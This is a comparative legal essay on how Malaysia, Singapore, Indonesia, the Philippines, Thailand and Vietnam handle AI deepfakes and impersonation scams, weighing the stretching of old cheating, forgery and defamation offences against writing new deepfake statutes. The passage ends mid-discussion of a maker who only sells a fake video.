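# Using Existing Defamation, Fraud and Forgery Law Against AI Deepfakes and Impersonation, or Writing New Statutes: Southeast Asia Compared

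## What are the choices when AI is used to fake a person?

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can produce a video of a real person saying things they never said. The Malaysia Cyber Consumer Association warned in November that a smartphone and a 15-second audio clip are enough to fake an election candidate, according to The Star's *Election deepfakes now ‘dangerously accessible’, says cyber consumer group* (2026). People use these fakes to sell bogus investments, humiliate classmates, damage rivals and mislead voters.

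Every country in Southeast Asia already punishes cheating and forgery, and nearly all of them punish defamation. Lawmakers wrote most of these offences without AI in mind. A government that wants to act against AI fakes can apply the existing offences or pass a law that names the new conduct. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam combine the two approaches in different proportions. The balance matters partly because it affects how much parody and criticism the police can act against along with fraud.

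### What counts as a deepfake

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has wholly or partly generated or altered. Much of it is harmless, such as a film that makes an ageing actor look thirty again or a generated voice that answers a company's telephone. A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that seems to show a real person or event and could pass as authentic. AI impersonation is the use of synthetic media to pass as another person, real or invented.

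Deepfakes and AI impersonation overlap, but either can occur without the other. A swindler who uses AI to appear as a prime minister on a video call is doing both. A student who puts a classmate's face on a naked body has made a deepfake but is not impersonating anyone. A swindler who has a chatbot write love letters from an invented widower is impersonating someone without using a deepfake.

Official definitions of "deepfake" differ, and a statute's definitions determine what it covers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (2024) uses the term for any synthetically created or manipulated image, video or audio, which, read literally, includes every special effect in a film. The European Union's AI Act has a longer definition, which the European Commission (2026) divides into four tests: the content must appreciably resemble its subject; the subject must be "existing"; the subject must be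 a person, object, place, entity or event; and the content must falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful.

The Commission reads "existing" more broadly than one might expect, to cover anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic but wholly invented person therefore qualifies, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The Commission judges whether content falsely appears authentic by considering its foreseeable audience, with special regard for children and the elderly, regardless of whether the maker meant to deceive.

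That definition is very wide, which is tolerable because it only requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) record that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Nobody goes to prison for the deepfake as such. The same breadth would be harder to accept in a criminal offence. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, also uses almost identical words to define deepfakes in a study of Southeast Asia.

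### What the fakes do

When INTERPOL consulted police forces in the region, the threat they mentioned most often was the impersonation of public figures. The purpose is usually a scam. The most elaborate case so far comes from Singapore. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a man who received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the secretary to the cabinet and invited him to a private meeting. On the Zoom call that followed, he saw deepfakes of the prime minister, the president, a cabinet minister and several foreign dignitaries discussing funding tied to the Strait of Hormuz. A fake lawyer then took over, and the man lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

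Most swindlers use simpler methods, such as fake videos and advertisements. Xinhua's *Brunei central bank warns public against AI-generated scam videos* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the bank warned of a video that impersonated a senior government official to promote an investment scheme and falsely claimed that the product met the bank's standards. AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) reported that in October the Singapore police found Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated officers offered to help people recover money lost to scams. Fake investment pitches of this kind date back to at least December 2023, when the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore recorded two, one with the face of Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, and one with that of his deputy, Lawrence Wong. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Warns Public on Deepfake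 Investment Scams Impersonating Prominent Personalities* (2024) said that such videos usually start on social media and that people then pass them along through messaging apps.

Intimate deepfakes are synthetic sexual or nude images of a real person, made or shared without consent. The victims need not be famous, and often no money is involved. In April 2025 a teenage boy in Malaysia was accused of making and selling explicit deepfakes of girls at his school. An Indonesian university student was accused of doing much the same with photographs taken from his classmates' social media accounts, with at least 37 people affected. In November 2024 blackmailers sent more than 100 public servants in Singapore demands for US$50,000 each, backed by doctored sexual images. INTERPOL collected all three cases, and its study also reports that police have recorded few synthetic-media cases compared with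 how large officers perceive the problem to be.

Damage to reputation is often a by-product of something else. Bloomberry Resorts Corporation, a Philippine casino company, has had to tell the public that its chairman, Enrique Razon, never endorsed the investments that manipulated videos show him promoting. Viewers who believe the videos may lose their savings. Mr Razon suffers no loss he could put a figure on, but some of those viewers will associate him with the money they lost.

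Political falsehood is the hardest of these harms to fit into the old offences, because it may have no victim a court could identify. CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported an investigation that found about 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia, with more than 3 million views in total. The AI-generated women have no reputation to lose because they do not exist, and a false claim about a country does not obviously take money from anyone. Some fakes depict a real person who has died, such as the synthetic video of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's founding prime minister, that circulated before the 2025 general election.

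### Elements, crimes and civil claims

Whether an old offence covers any of this depends on its elements, which are the facts that a prosecutor or claimant must prove for an offence or claim to succeed. Cheating, in the penal codes of British colonial origin, requires (very roughly) that the accused deceived someone and thereby induced that person to hand over property, or to do something harmful that the person would not otherwise have done. A prosecutor who proves the deception but not the inducement will lose. The useful question about an old offence is therefore which of its elements is missing in a given deepfake case. If a boy sends a fake nude of a classmate round his school, to people who all know that it is fake, he has perhaps deceived nobody, and cheating is then the wrong charge.

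The answer also depends on who brings the case. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must meet a high standard of proof ("beyond reasonable doubt" in common-law courts), and can ask for a fine or imprisonment. In a civil case, the injured person sues, usually on a lower standard of proof, and asks for money or an order to stop. Defamation is both a crime and a ground for a civil suit in most of Southeast Asia, so a person whose face appears in a damaging deepfake may be able to complain to the police, sue, or do both. However, a civil suit is of little use if the victim cannot find the person responsible.

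Chesterman (2024) observes in *Lawful but Awful* that online fraud typically already carries criminal penalties or civil remedies, and that the difficulty is identifying the culprits. He sees the gap in the law as related conduct that causes social harm but is not an existing crime or civil wrong. If he is right, a new offence of AI fraud would do little to help the authorities find unknown fraudsters.

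### Four courses open to a state

The quickest choice is stretching, which means applying general law (offences and claims not written with AI in mind) to AI-made content through interpretation, without new legislation. For example, the police charge a swindler who used a deepfake with cheating, and the court decides whether that offence covers the conduct. The legality principle limits this approach because it bars a state from punishing conduct that its law did not clearly prohibit at the time.

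A legislature can also amend a definition in the general law. For example, it could provide that "document" in the forgery chapter includes a video file and leave the rest of the chapter unchanged. A single amendment can fix several offences at once, but it also applies to cases that don't involve deepfakes. Peru did something similar in 2025, when it amended its criminal code to make the use of AI an aggravating factor in existing crimes.

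A government can also enact a deepfake statute, a new law or amendment that specifically targets generated or manipulated content. Its drafters choose what must be proved, so they can leave out elements of existing law that make deepfake cases difficult. Singapore's ban on manipulated election advertising, for example, covers realistic but false representations of candidates and does not require financial loss. South Korea's 2024 amendments on sexual deepfakes cover people who merely possess or view them. A deepfake statute need not be criminal. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to give people control over digital imitations of their own face and voice.

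The remaining option is to require platforms to assess risks, act on complaints, label material or take it down. These duties can work even when the maker of a video is unknown or in another country. But they leave the first decision about what is fake to a company that has its own reasons to delete when in doubt. They also often apply to a platform's systems more than to any particular fake. In December 2025, for example, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the EU's Digital Services Act for deceptive verification practices and for shortcomings in its advertising repository and in the access it gave researchers.

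Governments seldom choose a single approach, and they have mostly added new measures to old ones without replacing them. In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) coded 409 laws, bills and policies on false and harmful online information from around the world, dated between 1995 and 2025. Platforms were among the targets of 38% of the instruments adopted before 2016 and 69% of those from 2023 to 2025, while the share aimed at individual creators fell from 89% to 65%. Deepfakes or other synthetic content hardly appeared before 2020, but featured in 17 instruments from 2023 to 2025, about 9% of the total for those years.

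In compiling these figures, Abbas and colleagues left out ordinary defamation, obscenity and national security laws unless they contained specific provisions on false or harmful information, and they counted penal code provisions only where these explicitly applied to online expression. A country that prosecuted every deepfake under a nineteenth-century cheating section would therefore add nothing to the count. The dataset is a good guide to how much governments are enacting, but it cannot show how much they manage with existing law.

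### The region's legal families

When a court applies an old legal term to new facts, the rulings it consults depend partly on where its code came from. The penal codes of Malaysia, Singapore and Brunei descend from the Indian Penal Code of 1860, a British attempt to put all of the criminal law into one comprehensible text. *The codification enterprise* calls it the longest-serving criminal code in the common law world. The Straits Settlements, the colony to which Singapore belonged, enacted their version in 1871, and Singapore Academy of Law's *The Development Of Criminal Law And Criminal Justice* describes it as almost an exact copy of the Indian original. The 2008 edition of Singapore's *Penal Code* prints the number of the matching Indian section beneath its own provisions. All three countries also inherited the common law, in which earlier decisions of the higher courts bind the lower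 ones. A judge in Kuala Lumpur deciding whether a video is a "document" can look to rulings from Singapore or Delhi on nearly the same words. Those rulings are not binding, but lawyers will certainly cite them.

Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos have codes in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe. ("Civil law" here means a legal tradition, not private lawsuits as opposed to criminal prosecutions.) In these countries, the code is the main authority and individual judgments carry less formal weight. Indonesia took its code from the Dutch and replaced it with a national one that came into force in January 2026. French rule influenced the law of Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, and socialist law later reshaped it in Vietnam and Laos. Thailand was never colonised by a European power but chose to adopt codes based on European models.

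The Philippines has a mixed legal system. Its Revised Penal Code of 1930 has Spanish roots. Its constitutional law, including the protection of speech, draws heavily on American law, as does the weight its courts give to precedent.

A country's legal family is a fair guide to how its judges will interpret an existing offence, but a poor guide to whether its parliament will create a new one. Singapore and India inherited the same penal code, and both let administrative authorities order corrections or removals. The United Kingdom and Australia are also common-law countries but have relied more on platform duties, as Abbas and colleagues point out.

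### The bank chairwoman

An invented case makes these laws easier to compare. Someone uses AI to make a video of a bank's chairwoman, a real woman whom many viewers would recognise, and the video appears on a social media platform. In it she recommends an investment scheme and admits to a theft, though she did neither.

A swindler would be unlikely to have the chairwoman in his fake video confess to stealing, but a video with both a sales recommendation and a confession could involve three old offences. The recommendation may defraud viewers, the confession may defame the chairwoman, and the file, which appears to record something that never happened, may or may not be a forgery. Fake videos of company leaders are fairly common. The Philippine bank BDO warns customers in its *Bank Advisories* that videos of its senior leaders are circulating and that all of them are fake.

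Three changes to the facts make the case harder.

Suppose the maker labels the video as satire. The chairwoman is still real and the words are still false, but a viewer who reads the label should not be fooled, and the maker may be making a point about banks. Under the EU rules, an evidently satirical deepfake is still a deepfake, but the maker can disclose this in a lighter way that does not spoil the joke. The European Commission reads "evidently" strictly, so a label that few people notice might not be enough. The label can also be lost when people share the clip elsewhere.

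Suppose instead that the maker never shares the video, and someone finds it on a laptop, perhaps the police during another investigation. Nobody has lost money or thinks worse of the chairwoman. People who think the law should wait for harm would leave the maker alone. Their position looks strong if the video is about investments but weaker if it is sexual, the kind of video South Korea targeted when it made possession a crime.

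Or suppose the "chairwoman" does not exist, and a generator produced her face and voice. Viewers can lose as much money to her as to the real one, but there is no woman to defame, nobody whose consent is missing, and no original to compare with the video. Under the narrow definition, the video is AI impersonation but not a deepfake, because it shows no real person or event. It is still a deepfake under the European Commission's reading, because a woman like her could plausibly exist.

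## Why stretch old law, why write new law, and how far may a court go?

If the police caught the man who made the bank chairwoman's video, a prosecutor in Malaysia could charge him with cheating that week, under nineteenth-century wording. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough. Their argument began long before deepfakes, and its best-known exchange compares internet law to a "law of the horse".

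In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk to a conference on internet law, the US federal appeals judge Easterbrook (1996) doubted that internet law was a subject at all. Courts hear many cases about people who sell horses, race them or are kicked by them, he said, but a student who read only the kicking cases would learn little about liability for injuries. He advised getting the general rules right and then applying them to computers. He also thought that predictions about technology, including his own, were worthless.

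### The case for the law a country already has

The case for stretching old law rests on the claim that a wrong consists in what one person does to another, whatever the tool. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of this claim. A thief who uses a sword and a thief who uses a 3D-printed gun commit the same wrong, and in fraud it makes no difference whether the lie is spoken, written or visual. For cheating this is surely right. A swindler who wore a rubber mask of the chairwoman on a video call would commit the same wrong as one who used software to copy her face, and nobody would think the mask required a new statute.

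But a new tool can remove a condition on which an old rule depended, as Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse*. His example was the sale of pornography. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is twelve, so a ban on selling to children works. A website in 1999 could not see its visitors, so the same ban achieved much less. Voice cloning has had a similar effect on the law of fraud. A familiar voice on the telephone used to be decent evidence of who was calling, and the law could rely on ordinary caution for the rest. Cloning has weakened that evidence, though the wording of the cheating offence has not changed.

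Easterbrook, discussing cheap copying, thought that when the law becomes easier to break, the state should spend more on prosecution and leave the substance of the law alone. That is good advice for scams, where the usual difficulty is finding the swindler. But it does not help a schoolgirl whose classmates all know that a nude picture of her is fake, because prosecutors would have no deception to prove.

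Dickinson's evidence on deepfakes is thin. The part of his article with "deep fakes" in its heading discusses manipulative web design, such as countdown timers for sales that have no time limit. His best legal tools there are American consumer protection statutes, in which legislatures dropped the older law of fraud's requirement to prove that the seller meant to defraud. His case is mainly against laws about particular technologies, and much less against legislating.

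A technology-neutral rule applies whatever tool a person uses, and a technology-specific rule names the tool. The difference is one of degree. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard (2021) give the example of a park that might ban AK-47s, or guns, or weapons, or any activity that might hurt somebody. People who favour stretching old law expect broader wording to last longer. They can point to examples such as a New York law that still requires public passenger lifts to have a seat for the operator, although most lifts stopped having operators long ago. A statute written around the face-swapping software of 2019 could become outdated in the same way.

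But neutral wording leaves police officers, prosecutors and judges to decide what the law covers, after the event. The more general the rule, the more power passes to them from the legislature, which matters most in countries where people have reason to distrust the police. Neutral wording can also rest on an assumption that nobody noticed. The old rule that landowners owned the air above their land up to the heavens mentioned no technology, and it survived until people began to fly. Crootof and Ard see some merit in laws that become outdated quickly, because legislators who know little about a technology may do less damage with a law that stops mattering when the technology changes.

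Old law also has the advantage of being in force. Bennett Moses (2007) argues in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* that people exaggerate how often new technology makes old law unworkable. Traffic rules, for example, clearly apply to cars with electric windows. A Massachusetts court accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had accepted one at the end of a telegram.

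The first comparison used to fit a new technology under old law can be hard to undo. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 required submarines to follow the rules for surface warships, including the duty to see a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine has no room for another ship's crew, and commanders widely ignored the rule in the Second World War, but it still binds the states that agreed to it. Stretching old law can also take away the pressure for a better one, because legislators can reply that a law already exists.

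Dickinson also objects that special statutes add new duties on top of old ones, give lobbyists a chance to reopen principles that courts had settled, and tend to punish conduct done one way while ignoring the same conduct done another. A law against AI-made fakes of the chairwoman, for example, would not cover a human impressionist who impersonated her. This last objection is fair against a badly drafted statute, but a legislature can meet it by naming the result instead of the software, much as American copyright law covers copying by any method "now known or later developed". Overlap between old and new law is mostly just a nuisance, provided that courts do not punish the same act twice.

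### The case for a new statute

Citizens ought to be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, and that is easier when a statute names the conduct than when a judge stretches a Victorian section to cover it. Crootof and Ard think this clarity is especially important where basic rights are at stake, as in criminal law. Swindlers already know that swindling is a crime, so advance notice matters more to people whose conduct is near the legal line, such as a satirist who labels her clip or a man who makes a video and keeps it on his laptop.

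Reformers also argue that old offences lack elements that fit the new harm. Bennett Moses gives four reasons why law may have to change when technology does: new conduct may need its own rule, people may be unsure how existing rules apply, those rules may cover too much or too little, or the reason for them may have disappeared. In vitro fertilisation, for example, left existing rules covering too little. Once embryos could exist outside the body, somebody could steal one, but in most jurisdictions this was not a crime because the law did not treat an embryo as property with a fixed value.

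Not all the gaps that campaigners find in existing law are real, so anyone who claims one should have to identify the statutory element that is missing. The Penang Institute, a Malaysian think tank, lists several gaps in Malaysian law. It is right about the Computer Crimes Act 1997, which punishes unauthorised access and so does not cover a swindler who clones a voice with software he has paid for. The institute also worries that defamation law presumes a human author, but a person who posts a fake video has plainly published it. The Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 covers realistic images of someone who appears to be a child, contrary to the institute's claim that Malaysia's child abuse law protects only real children and so cannot reach AI-generated images.

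A gap in the law may exist for a good reason, so reformers who show that no offence covers an unshared deepfake video still have to explain why one should. Chesterman observes that a hateful lie in a private diary is no crime, and he found in 2024 that few countries punished people merely for making synthetic sexual images of adults. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, partly on the ground that making it "creates no victims".

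Advocates of new statutes have a stronger case on remedies. The schoolgirl wants the picture taken down tonight more than she wants a conviction next year. *Why Malaysia needs stronger laws against AI-generated deepfakes*, published by the Malaysian reform group Aliran, calls for a round-the-clock unit to help victims and arrange rapid takedowns, because the harm grows for as long as the fake stays up.

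The American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had reached a related conclusion in *Deep Fakes* (2019), an early and much-cited legal study. They found that many existing torts and crimes would apply, but that victims would often be unable to identify the makers or bring them to court. They opposed a flat ban, since people alter images for many harmless reasons. They proposed instead that American platforms should keep their immunity from suit only if they took reasonable steps against unlawful uses. They also described the "liar's dividend", a harm that is much harder to legislate against. Once everyone knows about deepfakes, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as one.

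Lessig would call duties on platforms regulation through code, meaning the software and hardware that determine what people can do online. A state can order a platform to build in a label or a check on uploads, and the software then largely enforces the rule. Lessig warned that users may mistake the restriction for a natural feature of the website and, not knowing a government chose it, have no reason to vote against it. He wanted such rules to be no wider than their legitimate purpose requires. By that test, an order to label AI-made faces is easier to defend than one that makes all uploaders prove their identity.

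The most attractive argument for new statutes is that they can protect speech better than old offences do. An offence of sending "false" or "offensive" content may catch cartoonists, while a law confined to realistic fakes of real people, made to deceive or injure, does not. The Aliran writer therefore wants laws aimed at criminal intent and demonstrable harm, with a strong clause on free expression.

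Parliaments do not have to draft that way, however. Chesterman counted 45 national laws on online falsehood in 2016 and 151 in 2023, and less free countries tended to adopt them first. In 2019, the year Singapore enacted its own falsehoods law, the country's Media Literacy Council had to apologise after its public education campaign gave satire as an example of fake news. Even a well-drafted statute does little to protect speech unless the legislature also repeals or narrows any broad older offence, because the police can otherwise go on using it.

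### Punishing only what the law already forbade

Governments may settle these policy questions as they please, but the legality principle gives criminal courts less freedom. Under Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, no one may be convicted of an act that was not a crime under national or international law when they committed it, or given a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time. States may not suspend this rule even in a public emergency.

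Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos and Timor-Leste are parties to the Covenant. Malaysia, Singapore, Brunei and Myanmar had not joined it by 2025, but Article 7 of Malaysia's constitution and Article 11 of Singapore's contain nearly the same rule.

A new deepfake offence therefore cannot apply to a video made and posted before the offence came into force, so prosecutors have only the old law for those cases. The principle also limits how far judges can stretch the old law, because convicting someone under a meaning that nobody could have expected is also retroactive punishment.

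Civil courts have more freedom than criminal courts to stretch old law. A common-law judge can extend an existing claim to new facts and award damages, and judges built much of the law of civil wrongs this way. Dickinson bases his confidence in general law mostly on civil liability in American common law, so his view does not fully apply to a penal code.

In civil-law countries, the limit is a ban on punishment by analogy, which means convicting someone whose conduct the court accepts is outside the words of an offence because it resembles conduct inside them. Article 1 of Indonesia's new criminal code contains this ban, although Article 2 leaves room for unwritten customary law. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a similar ban. Thailand's and Vietnam's codes allow punishment only for acts that the law defines as offences. In the Philippines,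 which has a mixed legal system, a judge who thinks conduct deserves punishment but finds that no law covers it may not convict, and must report to the president why it should become a crime.

Judges may still interpret criminal statutes, but two old cases about electricity show how hard the limit is to draw. Germany's highest court held in 1899 that tapping electric current was not theft, because theft required the taking of a thing and current was not a thing. The legislature created a special offence the following year. In 1921 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a dentist who had stopped his electricity meter with a needle. It reasoned that electricity could count as "goods" because it had value and one person could take it from another. Indonesian lawyers, whose old code came from the Dutch, still study that case. The two courts disagreed about whether the wording of a theft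 law could cover electricity, but neither claimed a power to punish conduct outside that wording.

Common-law judges traditionally read criminal statutes strictly and gave the accused the benefit of any doubt about their meaning, and Philippine courts follow the same rule. But Malaysia and Singapore have legislated that judges should prefer the reading that promotes an Act's purpose. Singapore's High Court held in 2007 that this applies to criminal statutes too, so judges there should read a statute strictly only if its words are still ambiguous after they have considered its purpose.

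A judge who interprets a law by its purpose will stretch it further than one who reads it strictly, but only within limits. Singapore's Court of Appeal said in 2017 that a court should first find the meanings the words can bear, then identify the law's purpose, and then choose the meaning that serves it. The purpose cannot supply a meaning that the words lack. A useful general test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding in Southeast Asia. It said in 1995 that judges may clarify an offence case by case if the result fits the essence of the offence and the accused could reasonably have foreseen it.

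### Reading a word and inventing an element

Suppose the chairwoman's video leads to a forgery charge, and the prosecutor asks the court to read "document" to include a video file. The drafters of the Indian Penal Code had paper in mind, but a file, like a letter, records something that people rely on as evidence. If the court agrees, it has settled what "document" covers, but the prosecutor must still prove the rest of the offence, including that the document was false in the sense the offence requires and that the accused had the necessary intent. The accused could hardly claim he had no idea that a faked recording might count as a faked document.

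Suppose a prosecutor charges the schoolboy with cheating, although his classmates all knew the nude was fake. The judge may believe, perhaps rightly, that the girl has suffered more than many people who lose money to fraud. But if he convicts on that ground, he is legislating, however just the result. No meaning of "deceive" covers people who know the truth, so he has gone beyond interpreting the word broadly and replaced the element of deception with humiliation.

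Some cases are difficult. If a man uses a deepfake to pass a bank's facial recognition check, and no human ever looks at it, has he deceived a person? A penal code may count a company as a person, so a court could hold that he deceived the bank through its software. It could also hold that nobody can deceive a machine, and that the bank believed nothing. The wording allows both readings. The British Parliament settled the question by statute in the Fraud Act 2006, under which a false representation to a machine is enough.

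Prosecutors may never need to ask a judge to stretch an old offence. If the facts don't satisfy every element of cheating or forgery, they can look for an offence with fewer elements, such as a ban on sending false or offensive content, whose wording may cover the deepfake. The legality principle is also an argument against vague offences, but its ban on analogy doesn't help a defendant whose conduct clearly falls within the wording of one.

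## Does fraud law already cover AI impersonation scams?

Existing fraud law covers the ordinary AI impersonation scam. If a viewer believes a deepfake video of a chairwoman and sends money, a prosecutor in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or the Philippines can charge a fraud offence as the law is now worded. The codes differ when the scam fails, when the scammer deceives software rather than a person, when the maker of the video only sells it, or when the victim gives up a password but loses no money.

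### The elements of cheating

Section 415 of Malaysia's Penal Code defines two forms of cheating, both of which involve inducing a victim by deception. In the first, the accused fraudulently or dishonestly induces the victim to hand over property or let somebody keep it. In the second, the accused intentionally induces the victim to act, or fail to act, in a way the victim otherwise would not have, and the result harms or is likely to harm any person "in body, mind, reputation or property". Section 420 punishes dishonestly inducing someone to hand over property with one to ten years in prison and whipping.

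The chairwoman's video easily meets the property limb. The maker falsely represents that she recommends the scheme, and a viewer pays because he believes it. The deception need not be the sole or main inducement, so the defence would not succeed by arguing that the viewer cared more about the promised returns than about her endorsement. The maker acts dishonestly by seeking the money while knowing the endorsement is false.

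None of these elements mentions a tool, so impersonating someone with a rubber mask or with face-copying software leads to the same charge. A swindler who has a chatbot write his lies is still deceiving the reader, much as if he had hired a novelist. AI matters mainly as evidence, since the prompts and source clips on his laptop can show that he knew the endorsement was false. That knowledge is harder to prove against people who become involved later, and someone who reposts the video because he believed it has not cheated anyone.

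The other codes ask for broadly similar things but differ on what the lie must bring about.

| Offence | What the lie must bring about | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Penal Code s 420 | The victim hands over property | 10 years |
| Singapore, Penal Code s 420 | The victim hands over property | 10 years |
| Singapore, Penal Code s 424A | Nothing; a dishonest false representation is enough | 20 years |
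| Thailand, Criminal Code s 341 | The swindler obtains property, or someone signs, revokes or destroys a document of legal right | 3 years, or up to 7 if he also poses as someone else and lies to the public |
| Philippines, Revised Penal Code art 315 (estafa, or swindling) | The victim parts with money or property and suffers a loss that a court can value | Depends on the sum, up to 20 years |
| Indonesia, Criminal Code art 492 | The victim hands over goods, gives credit, or acknowledges or cancels a debt | 4 years |

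The Penang Institute is more pessimistic about Malaysian law, arguing that the gap in the Computer Crimes Act leaves prosecutors with weaker charges. But its survey of the Penal Code covers forgery, defamation and obscenity and omits cheating, a serious charge that carries up to ten years in prison and whipping. The institute makes a stronger case that most of these scams start abroad and that Malaysia cannot freeze assets quickly across borders.

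Singapore now has a separate offence for cheating by remote communication, which applies whether or not the scammer uses AI. Section 416B, in force since 30 December 2025, covers anyone who carries out the deception mainly through the internet, a telephone, television or similar technology, according to *Penal Code 1871 s 416B* on Lawplayer, a website that reproduces Singapore statutes. If the offender obtains property that way, the court must order at least six strokes of the cane on top of any prison term, also according to Lawplayer. A deepfake on a video call plainly qualifies, as does a human mimic on the telephone. A scammer who showed an investor a deepfake video in person would probably face only the ordinary cheating offence.

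### Pretending to be somebody else

Penal codes of Indian origin also contain the offence of cheating by personation, in section 416. The accused must cheat by pretending to be some other person or by representing someone as a person they are not. Under an explanation in the section, the person impersonated may be real or imaginary. Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 416*, which gives the Singapore text, and LawX's *Section 416 of The Indian Penal Code, 1860* have nearly identical wording, including the illustrations of a swindler who passes himself off as a rich banker of the same name and another who pretends to be someone dead. Malaysia's section follows the same model.

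The nineteenth-century offence of cheating by personation therefore covers a swindler who appears on a call as a chairwoman with an AI-generated face and an invented name. It would also cover a swindler who used a deepfake of the late Lee Kuan Yew to ask for donations by phone.

However, the personation offence fits a live call better than a posted video. On a call, the swindler uses the chairwoman's face and answers as her. When he posts a fake clip, he lies about what she said but may never pretend to be anyone. A prosecutor could argue that he represents the figure on the screen to be someone she is not, but that figure is not a person. Few prosecutors will need to make this argument. In Malaysia, section 420 is the simpler charge and has a higher maximum sentence than personation, which carries at most seven years.

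The Philippine and Indonesian provisions also cover invented identities, because they list a false name among the swindler's possible tricks. Thailand raises the maximum sentence when the swindler poses as another person, but it is unclear whether that person must exist. The doubt affects only the length of the sentence, because a lie about an invented banker still counts as deception under the basic offence. Thai police can pursue ordinary fraud only if the victim complains, normally within three months of learning of the offence and who committed it. Fraud on the public has no such condition, so police can act more freely against a clip posted publicly than against a private call that uses the same face.

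### When nobody pays

If the viewer notices that the chairwoman's lips don't match her voice and reports the advertisement, the offence of cheating is incomplete because nobody has been deceived. Malaysian prosecutors can still charge an attempt, which carries up to half the maximum prison term for the full offence, so up to five years in a section 420 case. Thailand and Indonesia also punish attempts, with up to two-thirds of the full sentence. Posting the advertisement or messaging a target should count as an attempt. Making the video without posting or sending it probably would not, since most courts would treat that as preparation.

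Singapore can prosecute without relying on attempt, because section 424A of its Penal Code punishes anyone who fraudulently or dishonestly makes a false representation, whether or not it was material (Lawplayer, *Penal Code 1871 s 424A*). The offence is complete when the person makes the representation. *Amendments to Penal Code introduced by Criminal Law Reform Act in force*, by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, traces the section to Britain's Fraud Act 2006 and notes that, unlike cheating, the offence does not require the lie to induce anyone to do anything.

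The government had the Libor scandal in mind. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* describes how bankers colluded to rig this benchmark interest rate, used in contracts around the world, in a scheme so complex that prosecutors struggled to show that victims had relied on the false figures. Deepfake advertising creates a more ordinary version of the same difficulty. Thousands of people see the clip, some invest, and most of those who do have also seen other advertisements and spoken to a friendly "adviser". Under section 424A the prosecutor can charge the posting of the clip without having to prove why each investor paid.

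Singapore's section 424A is broad. It carries a maximum of twenty years in prison, requires no victim, and applies even if the accused knew only that his statement might be untrue. The main safeguard is the requirement of fraud or dishonesty, which excludes a satirist who labels her clip, since she does not mean to gain by deceiving anyone. The 2019 amending Act, on Singapore Statutes Online, also provides that an act is not fraudulent if the intended advantage or detriment is too slight for a reasonable person to complain of. Section 424A does not apply where the lie is directly connected with a contract for goods or services, which might describe some fake investment platforms. Section 424B, in force since July 2023, covers those cases with the same maximum, so the exclusion mostly affects which section is charged.

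### When the swindler fools a machine

It is unclear whether a man deceives anybody when he uses a generated video of a chairwoman to pass her bank's automated identity check and empties her account. The doubt goes back to 1903, when an English judge defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe something false, which may not cover getting past software.

Singapore settled the point in 2019. Under two explanations added to section 415, a company can be deceived, and induced to act, even if none of its officers, employees or agents is. Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 415* includes the new illustration of a man who uses stolen credit card details to order concert tickets from an automated system. The man with the fake chairwoman is in the same position. The explanations apply only to companies and other bodies of persons, so they would not cover him if he used the video to unlock a private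 individual's phone. Section 424A would, since it covers representations submitted to any device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without a human involved.

Malaysia has not added these explanations, so its courts could still go either way. A prosecutor could argue that Singapore only made explicit what the shared wording had always meant. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Criminal Law Reform Bill passed in Parliament to reform Penal Code* does call the Singapore change a clarification. The defence would reply that a legislature seldom adds two explanations and an illustration to state what was already clear. Both arguments are reasonable, and a careful prosecutor would avoid them by charging unauthorised access with intent to defraud under the Computer Crimes Act 1997. That charge works well when the swindler breaks into the real chairwoman's account, but less well when he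 opens a new account with an invented face, because the bank lets anyone use its system to apply.

The Philippines has an offence well suited to the identity check. Under the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 (Republic Act 10175), computer-related fraud is the unauthorised input, alteration or deletion of data, or interference with a computer system, that causes damage and is done with fraudulent intent. The offence does not require that a person be deceived. If no damage has yet occurred, the court imposes a penalty one degree lower on the code's scale. Despite its name, the offence is a poor fit for ordinary internet scams, because a swindler who posts the chairwoman's video from his own Facebook account has not input any data without authority. The better charge is estafa, which the same Act punishes one degree more severely when the swindler uses information technology.

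Article 492 of Indonesia's new code requires the swindler to move a person to hand something over, so it is again hard to apply when the scam deceives software. But article 332 punishes unlawful access to someone else's electronic system, with up to eight years in prison for breaking through its security. Deceiving a bank's camera check can therefore carry a maximum sentence twice as long as deceiving a person. Thailand's fraud section also refers to deceiving a person, and its Computer Crime Act separately bars unauthorised access to protected systems.

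### When the maker only sells the video

If the maker of the chairwoman's video only sells it in a Telegram group for a flat fee, and never learns who watched it, he has deceived nobody. In Singapore he has also made no representation to any investor, so neither the cheating offence nor section 424A applies to him directly.

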